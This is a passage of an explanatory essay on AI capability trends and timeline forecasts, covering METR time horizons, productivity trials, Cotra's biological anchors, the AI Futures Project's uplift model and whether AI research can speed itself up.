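In November, METR published its newest results, which use much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Relaying The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in the news article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The table gives nearly the same rate, with the horizon rising from one hour in February 2025 to 40 hours in September 2026, or 5.3 doublings in about 19 months.

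The growth rate is much better established than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the estimated task times were consistently wrong by as much as one person's time differs from another's, every horizon would more than double or fall by more than half. The estimated growth rate could also be too low if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would seem shorter than they are and recent models less capable.

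### Exponential or steeper

Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The doubling time is seven months over the whole period but three or four months recently, so the line has bent upwards, and people disagree about why.

On one view, the time horizon inherently grows faster than exponentially. A person who can run a six-month project needs few new skills to run a twelve-month one, so later doublings should come more easily. A machine that did as well as people at tasks of every length would also have an infinite horizon. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after 4 / 0.1 = 40 months.

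The other view is that growth has been exponential throughout, but faster since 2024 because companies began training models to reason. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated doubling times of 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and stressed that even large increases in reinforcement learning had brought no sudden jump. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' compute.

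In METR's own test, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. But the test used only models up to March 2025, when the bend was hard to see.

Part of the apparent acceleration may come from how time horizons are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results for 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which would have made growth look faster than it was.

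This can't explain the pace since then, because the horizon doubled about every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, entirely beyond the easy stretch. A one-time speed-up fits the evidence best so far. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months (about 110 days), so by November 2026 the trend had neither slowed as the LessWrong post expected nor clearly sped up again. The change of tasks makes that comparison rough, and a growth rate that shrinks each doubling by only a few per cent would be hard to detect in two years of data.

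### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length in a 2025 essay, *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* Suppose a model has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its chance of success then halves with each additional *h* of task length, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

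chance of success = 0.5^(*t* / *h*)

The 80% horizon is then always 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR originally estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, so Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with the 15 minutes METR measured.

The formula matters most for work that needs high reliability, because it puts the 99% horizon at only 1/69 of the 50% horizon. A model that succeeds at 40-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% only on tasks of up to 35 minutes. Making it 99% reliable at 40-hour tasks would take another six doublings, or almost two years at the current rate. METR's logistic curve predicts more failures on short tasks and, with the value of *k* used above, gives a 99% horizon of only 11 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks.

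Mistakes don't seem to be random, though. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If mistakes were random, it would succeed about half the time on each two-hour task. Ord's formula can still describe the average over many tasks, but trying again helps less than the formula suggests, because some tasks contain a step the model can't do.

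### Combining many benchmarks

METR's horizon is measured on one family of tasks. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks by estimating how hard each one is and how able each model is, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI originally set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150. Claude Fable 5.2 (174) leads GPT-6 Astra (169) by five points, about a quarter of the gap between those two older models.

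Bogaart and colleagues report that the index has risen faster since companies added reasoning to their models in late 2024, and that Fable 5.2 is above even the faster trend. Applied to the index, a new statistical method gives Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

The speed-up may not extend to every ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. It found none on a fourth, WeirdML, but could easily have missed one because it had only about a year of earlier data. Programming and mathematics are the easiest subjects for reinforcement learning because programs can check the answers.

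### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics shows how far AI can go when answers are easy to check. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of unpublished math problems, and its hardest tier contains research-level problems that can take specialists weeks. In the summer of 2025, the leading models solved less than 10% of that tier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% in September 2026.

AI has since gone well beyond problems with known answers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder,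 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months.

These results show that AI can do more than repeat what people already know, but they are weaker evidence of its reliability. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) describes how, in October, OpenAI posted solutions or partial progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given a model, mostly with a single prompt each. A success rate of around 9% is very useful when each success settles or advances an open question and a computer can help pick out the correct proofs. It would be much less useful to an employer who had to read 4,000 business plans to find 372 good ones.

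### Programmers with and without AI

The most direct way to learn whether AI helps people work is to time them with and without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), with 16 programmers who had worked for years on large, mature software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one.

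The programmers took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2 to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. This makes it hard to trust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up. The slowdown itself is weaker evidence about AI in general, because the programmers knew their projects extremely well and used tools from early 2025.

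METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and 57 programmers, and described the results in February 2026. Programmers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took about 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thought the true gain was probably larger, since the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR therefore treated its figures as weak evidence and began looking for another trial design.

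One such design gives every participant AI and randomly assigns the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This gain is over another recent model, so the gain over working without AI is probably larger. But AI does best on tasks like this one, where the result is easy to measure.

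### Freelance projects and office tasks

Two larger tests compare AI's finished work with that of professionals, and their results look as if they contradict each other.

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the *Remote Labor Index* from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animation, architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, and the average price was about $630. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. When the index was published in October 2025, the best AI agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

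For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI asked professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The occupations came from nine of the largest sectors of the US economy. Other professionals then compared AI and human results without knowing which was which. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's in 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

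A GDPval task comes with full instructions and the necessary files, and requires one document, spreadsheet or presentation. A Remote Labor Index project, by contrast, can involve many files and specialised software, and a single broken file can make the whole delivery useless to a client.

The freelance result was also far lower than METR's horizons would lead us to expect. GPT-5's horizon was 3.6 hours, and the curve above gives a model with that horizon a 27% chance of completing an 11.5-hour task, but no agent came close to that rate. Some of the shortfall comes from the subject matter, since many of the projects depended on seeing or hearing the result and METR's tasks are mostly code. Still, a horizon measured on software didn't carry over to freelance work in general. The 2.5% result is weak evidence about today's models, whose horizons are about ten times as long.

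A newer test is small but closer to ordinary employment. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its index, on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

### Messy work

Critics of METR's chart object first that its tasks are unrealistic, as in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR largely agrees. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, and the agents METR tested did worse on its messier tasks. In 2025 METR staff reviewed code that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for 18 real software tasks. The code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the code they reviewed was good enough to use without changes, often because it lacked documentation or further tests.

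A related objection is that models don't learn on the job. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who has since come to expect faster progress, argued in 2025 that employees are valuable mainly because they build up knowledge of their work and learn from their mistakes, while a model starts afresh each time. Using METR's data, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors, who lacked this knowledge, took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. If that ratio holds for longer work, a 40-hour horizon corresponds to only two to eight hours of an experienced employee's time.

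Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tests the objection with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their own staff give to AI. At 80% success, the horizon he extrapolates from benchmarks is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He puts OpenAI's figure at only about 12 minutes and says it grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend.

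The gap is real, but the 80% horizon exaggerates it. Suppose, as an invented example, that 15% of the tasks staff hand over are impossible as described, whatever their length. A model would then have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and on METR's curve that alone would cut its 80% horizon to a fifth of what it would otherwise be.

The results are quite different at a 50% success rate. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the tasks that take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. If these tasks are treated as three hours long, METR's curve implies that the 50% horizon rose from about 45 minutes to two and a half hours, doubling every four months. The October figure is within the two to eight hours that the maintainers' ratio suggests. If so, AI is many months behind on messy work compared with clean work, but is improving at a similar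 rate on both. This is only a rough check, because staff may have changed what they ask AI to do between March and October.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons also grew exponentially in other fields, such as self-driving and operating a computer through its graphical interface, but from very different levels. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Computer use has continued to improve. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer tasks, at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor.

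Judgment is the hardest part to measure. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. In June, Mythos 5 had also shown poor judgment when it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task, and METR thought the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

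Some people who use the newest models every day are much more impressed. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens testing GPT-6 Astra on practical tasks and put it in a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Such reports are weaker evidence than timed work, because programmers in METR's first trial misjudged even whether AI had made them faster. But METR's later measurements support them, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes METR's finding that the pace of capabilities progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled.

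## Models that turn the trends into a date

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster has to choose a threshold for it to reach. The time left is the distance to that threshold divided by the rate of growth. Forecasters have measured the distance in training compute, the length of tasks, the speed of programmers and revenue. Cotra's 2020 model gave a median of about 2050 for transformative AI. In August 2026, a simple model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave May 2028 for a narrower milestone, the *automated coder*. This is AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it for coding.

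### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could afford to train a single model capable of transforming the world. She used the human brain, an existing example of general intelligence, to estimate how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods. Her central estimate was that a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. She assumed a transformative model would need ten times as many, to allow for less efficient designs.

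To get from that speed to a total, Cotra needed to know how much experience the model would learn from. Four of her six anchors use this formula:

training compute = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The seconds per example, which Cotra called the *effective horizon length*, are the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. This might be about a second for predicting the next word, but months or years for learning a difficult new skill. (METR's time horizon is a different measure.) The number of examples grows with the number of parameters. For three of these anchors, Cotra estimated about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters by comparison with existing networks, while the genome anchor assumes far fewer. If the model needs one 30-second example per parameter, the total is 10¹⁶ × 30 × (3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 10³² FLOP.

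The table gives Cotra's weights, with the medians as Epoch AI summarises them.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | Training resembles a brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Examples last from a second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | The model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but examples last years | 10³³ | 10% |
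| Medium horizon | Examples last from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Examples last from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that even the total computation performed over evolution would be too little. That total is a very rough estimate based on 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with a worm's brain performing 10⁴ operations a second, over 10¹⁶ seconds.

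The lifetime anchor starts much lower, at 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. She also lowered the probability of every amount below 10²⁷ FLOP, reasoning that if so little were enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model already.

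She then estimated when someone could afford each amount. She assumed that from 2025 the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, and better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years. The largest training budget would double every two years until it reached 1% of the biggest economy's GDP. Combined with the anchors, these assumptions gave transformative AI about an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

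Cotra also ran the model with inputs she considered conservative or aggressive. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the chance of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% with the conservative inputs, 18% with her best guess, and 45% with the aggressive inputs. The median date with the conservative inputs was 2090.

### Why 2050 now looks too late

Cotra's largest known error was in the growth rate of effective compute, not the anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) compares her inputs with Epoch AI's later data. She expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Most of the gap came from algorithmic progress, which she estimated at about 1.3 times a year and Epoch AI at 3. She had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers and adjusted its rate downward. She warned that she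 had spent less time on this input than on any other.

The assumed growth rate of effective compute can move the forecast date by about nine years. As a rough calculation, suppose the threshold is 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods, near the middle of Cotra's distribution. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so effective compute has to grow by 10.5 orders of magnitude. This would take 19 years (until 2039) at 3.6 times a year and ten years (until 2030) at 10.7 times a year. Cotra's own date is later than 2039 because growth in her model slows after 2025.

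Astral Codex Ten reports a similar result from John Crox, who put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's 2023 extension of the model and got 2030 instead of 2043. But the new date is only as reliable as the new rate of algorithmic progress. With Patel and Han's rate of 1.6 times a year instead of 3, the calculation above gives 2034.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* had identified part of the problem. Cotra gave a wide distribution for the compute required but single numbers for the growth rates, so her final result did not reflect her uncertainty about growth. Finding a weak input does not show which way it is wrong. The comment argued that Cotra was too optimistic about hardware, which would make the correct date later than 2050.

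### Do the anchors tell us anything about machines?

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach, arguing that a brain and a computer program can reach the same ability in very different ways, so the number of operations a brain needs is a poor guide to the number a program needs. He also argued that new ideas could change the requirement suddenly, whereas Cotra's model assumes that efficiency improves smoothly. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* paraphrases him as predicting that, two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI 30 years away.

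Karnofsky replied in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on Cold Takes. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms but thought the method useful for limiting the range of plausible dates. He argued that training one enormous model is a brute-force approach. If it would work with a given amount of compute, a cleverer method would work with less, so transformative AI should arrive by the time the larger amount becomes affordable. Cotra thought there was a 90% chance that the total compute used by evolution, or less, would be enough.

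This defends a weaker claim than the one most people took from the report. An upper limit of 10⁴¹ FLOP is 14 orders of magnitude beyond GPT-6 Astra, so it limits dates this century only if compute keeps getting cheaper for decades. The blogger nostalgebraist complained for this reason that the model mostly restated an assumption about Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing. The middle anchors give tighter limits, but they depend on a guess about how much data a brain-sized network needs, which Yudkowsky said we couldn't learn from biology.

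Cotra's method has held up better than her date. Since 2020, AI has improved mainly through more compute and steadily better methods, as she assumed, without the sort of sudden change Yudkowsky had in mind. But Yudkowsky also argued that transformative AI would arrive before 2050, whether deep learning succeeded quickly or researchers replaced it with something better, and most forecasters have since moved toward earlier dates.

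In 2022 Cotra also brought her median date for transformative AI forward to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2030 to 15%. The main reason was that she lowered the threshold. She had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, including scientific research, but now thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the faster progress would soon deliver the rest. Such a model might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made it more plausible that it could be trained on short examples. Moving from the medium-horizon anchor to the short-horizon one lowers the median compute requirement by a factor of 300.

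### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

In 2023, Epoch AI tried to set the threshold without biology. Its *Direct Approach* uses the scaling law to estimate when a model could imitate an expert so well that a judge couldn't tell the two apart, even over a text as long as a scientific paper. A model that good could do the expert's written work, but a worse model might manage it too, so the estimate is an upper limit on the threshold.

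The reducible error in the scaling law is roughly the average evidence that each token gives a perfect judge. With the corrected constants, it is about 0.06 at 10²⁶ FLOP. A judge who wants to be 100 to 1 sure needs total evidence of ln 100 ≈ 4.6, which takes about 75 tokens. To fool that judge over a paper of 10,000 tokens, a model would need a reducible error of 0.00046, which would take about 10³⁸ FLOP under the same formula.

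Human judges are far from perfect. If they need 50 times as much text to reach the same confidence (an invented figure), the requirement falls to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which companies could reach before 2030. A guess about how much text judges need therefore changes the requirement by almost ten orders of magnitude. The approach also assumes that models learn by imitating text, which is less true now that companies rely on reinforcement learning.

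### AI 2027 and its timelines model

Later forecasters mostly predicted when AI would automate programming at AI companies, a nearer threshold than human-level AI. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a fictional company whose AI takes over coding, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent, all by the end of 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecast's median can fall years after its most likely year when it has a long tail of late dates.

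A separate timelines model supplied the date for the *superhuman coder*, a milestone slightly more demanding than the automated coder. One of its two methods extended METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. The other estimated when AI would reach the top score on a set of research tasks, and how long it would then take to progress to real engineering work. The model's median was December 2028. Eli Lifland, a co-author, put his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model.

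*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published by the blogger titotal in June 2025, mainly criticizes the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon might take 10% less time than the one before. Under that assumption, the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date, so the forecast hardly depends on how capable today's models are. The next table shows this for a first doubling of four months and a threshold of one working month, or 167 hours.

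| Horizon today | Months to threshold, each doubling 10% faster | Months to threshold, constant doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 22 | 30 |
| 1 minute | 30 | 53 |
| 1 second | 35 | 77 |

With the accelerating curve, assuming that today's AI is 3,600 times weaker delays the threshold by only 13 months. The predicted date therefore depends mostly on the assumed acceleration rather than on measurements. titotal also found that the assumed curve fitted METR's past data badly.

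The authors accepted some of the criticism and corrected the model, and in July 2025 Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033. They still thought later doublings would probably come faster, because doubling the length of an already long project requires few new skills. That is a fair argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't show that the figure should be 10%. In 2026 they listed disagreement about this curve among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons.

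### Three ways to set the threshold

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the 2025 model, simulates the growth of effective compute to estimate when it will reach the amount needed for an automated coder. Nobody knows that amount, so *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) infers it from three measures that are easier to observe.

*Time horizon*, the original choice, is the easiest of the three to measure, but nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years of work at 80% success to one year. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change brings the date forward by about six months. ryan_greenblatt expected AI research to start speeding up substantially at a horizon of one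 month. Going from one month to three years at the same rate takes another 5.2 doublings, or 21 months.

*Revenue* is the newest measure. The leading developer's yearly revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the authors extend that relationship and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. They expect growth to slow until revenue multiplies by five to seven each year. At those rates, a guess ten times larger delays the predicted date by 14 to 17 months. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers, neither of which has much to do with how well its models program.

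The authors give the most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They think the uplift an automated coder would bring is clearer than the horizon it would need, and they expect uplift's growth to be closer to exponential.

### The uplift calculation

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus 1. If it doubles every *d* months, the time to the threshold is:

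months = *d* × log₂((uplift at threshold − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the gain (uplift minus 1). The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. The next table shows the results of changing one input at a time.

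| Change | Months from August 2026 | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| Threshold is 10 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Threshold is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
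| Threshold is 100 | 33 | May 2029 |

The result isn't very sensitive to the threshold, because raising it from 10 to 100 adds only about three and a half doublings. The doubling time matters more, since it multiplies the total number of doublings needed. The largest range in the table comes from today's uplift, which should in principle be measurable. It matters so much because the formula subtracts 1 from the uplift, which makes the gain at 1.2 five times the gain at 1.04.

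The low values, 1.04 and 1.2, come from METR's second trial with programmers. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as close to a lower bound because METR thought the trial understated the gain. The high value comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, whose answers had a geometric mean of 4. Greenblatt had also privately estimated an uplift of 1.7 for AI research as a whole, which includes tasks that AI speeds up less than coding.

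### Can staff surveys give a growth rate?

Anthropic's surveys are also the main evidence for the doubling time. In September 2025, 30 of the company's heaviest users of its coding tool reported a median uplift of 1.25. Seven months later, with the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, the figure was 4. The gain above 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months. But Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term trend, so AI Futures Project lengthened its estimate of the doubling time to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because two researchers he respects thought growth was slower.

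Staff may misjudge how much AI helps them, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. Kokotajlo answers that this bias distorts the growth rate only if the bias changes over time. If staff always report twice the true gain, the doubling time stays the same.

That is correct, but the bias could easily have changed, because the two surveys asked different groups and summarised the answers differently. Suppose the first survey was accurate and the second exaggerated the gain threefold. The gain then rose from 0.25 to 1, or two doublings in seven months. With the same correction for Mythos Preview, the doubling time would be about six months, which moves the date from May to September 2028. The estimated growth rate is therefore robust to quite a large bias, but the estimate of today's uplift isn't. Correcting for the same exaggeration would lower the survey's 4 to 2, which matches Kokotajlo's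 estimate.

A reader of the forecast raised a different problem, which is that uplift measures people working with AI, but an automated coder has to work without them. If AI does 95% of a programmer's work instantly and the programmer does the other 5% at the usual speed, the uplift is 20. But if that 5% is essential, the company would get nothing done without its programmers.

The full model deals with this by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do eventually reaches 100%. It uses the growth of uplift to estimate when that will happen, and its median uplift at that point is 32. The authors think the true figure is lower because a company could use a lot of compute to have AI do the last few tasks inefficiently. That works if the remaining tasks are just hard for AI, but not if they depend on something AI can't do at all, such as knowing what the company wants.

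All three measures gave similar dates for the automated coder, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They tried to choose the inputs without looking at the results, but say they may have favoured their existing views without noticing, and Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his inputs. The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out regulation and deliberate pauses.

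In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues added a new input, METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. This led them to expect a *superhuman AI researcher*, a more demanding milestone than an automated coder, in 2027.

### What slower growth in compute does to the dates

The simple uplift model assumes a constant doubling time, although growth in compute may slow before 2030. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how such a slowdown would affect time horizons. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and methods improve only as fast as researchers can run experiments, which also takes compute. Once growth has settled down, this gives:

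growth rate of horizon = *s* × (1 + *r*) × growth rate of compute

Here *s* is the percentage by which the horizon grows when training compute grows by 1%, and *r* is the percentage by which methods improve when compute for experiments grows by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *s* at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for *r* at OpenAI. With these values, if compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles about every seven months, which matches METR's original trend. If compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, it doubles about every 28 months.

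To test whether *s* stays constant, they compared models of different sizes within two openly available families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single value of *s* fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the gains showed signs of flattening at the top. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute keeps growing at about the old rate until around 2028 and then slows. With this slowdown, an AI that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them comes after growth slows. If the returns to compute also diminish, even an AI that completes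 one-week tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

The model deliberately leaves out the possibility that AIs could speed up progress by doing research themselves, without more compute. Adding human researchers as an input barely changes the result, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Huge numbers of AIs doing the researchers' work would matter much more, so these delays apply only if compute is what limits research.

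The paper's reasoning holds up better than its dates. Its forecasts started from a seven-month doubling time, but horizons have since doubled every 3.6 months, reaching about 40 hours at 50% success in September 2026. At the usual ratio between the two, the 80% horizon would be about eight hours. The next table starts from these figures. In the last column, compute growth drops from 3.5 to 1.4 times a year at the end of 2028, as Nesov's argument suggests, and the horizon's doubling time rises proportionally, to 13 months.

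| Threshold | If the trend continues | If compute slows after 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One month at 50% | April 2027 | April 2027 |
| One month at 80% | January 2028 | January 2028 |
| One year at 80% | February 2029 | May 2029 |
| Three years at 80% | July 2029 | February 2031 |

A slowdown after 2028 doesn't change the date if one-month tasks are enough, but it delays the date by 19 months if three-year tasks are needed. All of these dates would be too early if the recent pace came from a one-time shift of compute into reinforcement learning.

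The same slowdown applies to the uplift calculation if uplift also depends on compute in this way. Kokotajlo's inputs still give May 2028, because uplift reaches the threshold before the slowdown begins. With today's uplift at 1.04, the date moves from April 2030 to December 2033. Modest disagreements about current uplift can therefore become large disagreements about dates once growth slows.

### Thresholds rest on judgment

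The threshold in each of these models depends partly on judgment. Cotra had to weigh six very different analogies, Epoch AI had to decide how good the judge would be, and the AI Futures Project had to imagine how fast a company's programmers would work just before the company could do without them. New measurements can improve estimates of the starting point and growth rate every few months, but nobody can confirm a threshold until AI has passed it.

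An error in the estimated compute requirement shifts the forecast date more when effective compute grows slowly. If a forecaster underestimates the effective compute required by a factor of 1,000, the forecast is about three years too early if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and ten years too early if growth slows to twofold a year.

The newer forecasts also give earlier dates partly because they are for a nearer milestone, an automated coder. Such a system could still be poor at choosing research directions, running a laboratory or working in a factory, so it might not be transformative in Karnofsky's sense. How soon transformative AI would follow depends largely on how much AI research speeds up once programming no longer needs people.

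## Whether AI research speeds itself up

The argument's fourth premise is that AI speeds up AI research, which brings better models sooner. This has probably begun at the leading companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, mostly because of AI. It is much less clear whether the process could sustain itself, and estimates differ on whether it could. Each improvement would have to speed up research enough to bring the next one sooner, even if the company added no chips or staff.

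### The feedback equation

Economists usually start from an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research in general. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, it is:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

*A* is software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work a company gets from a given set of chips. *R* is research effort.

The exponent λ (lambda) is the percentage by which progress speeds up when research effort grows by 1%. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.

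The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When *A* grows by 1%, its growth rate falls by β% unless research effort rises to make up for it.

While people do the research, *R* grows only when companies hire. But suppose AI does all of it on a fixed set of chips. When *A* doubles, the same chips do twice as much research, so *R* doubles too. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives:

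growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is less than β. To use invented numbers, suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If β is 0.4, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take just under three years, and the tenth takes less than two months. If β is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and ten doublings take about ten years.

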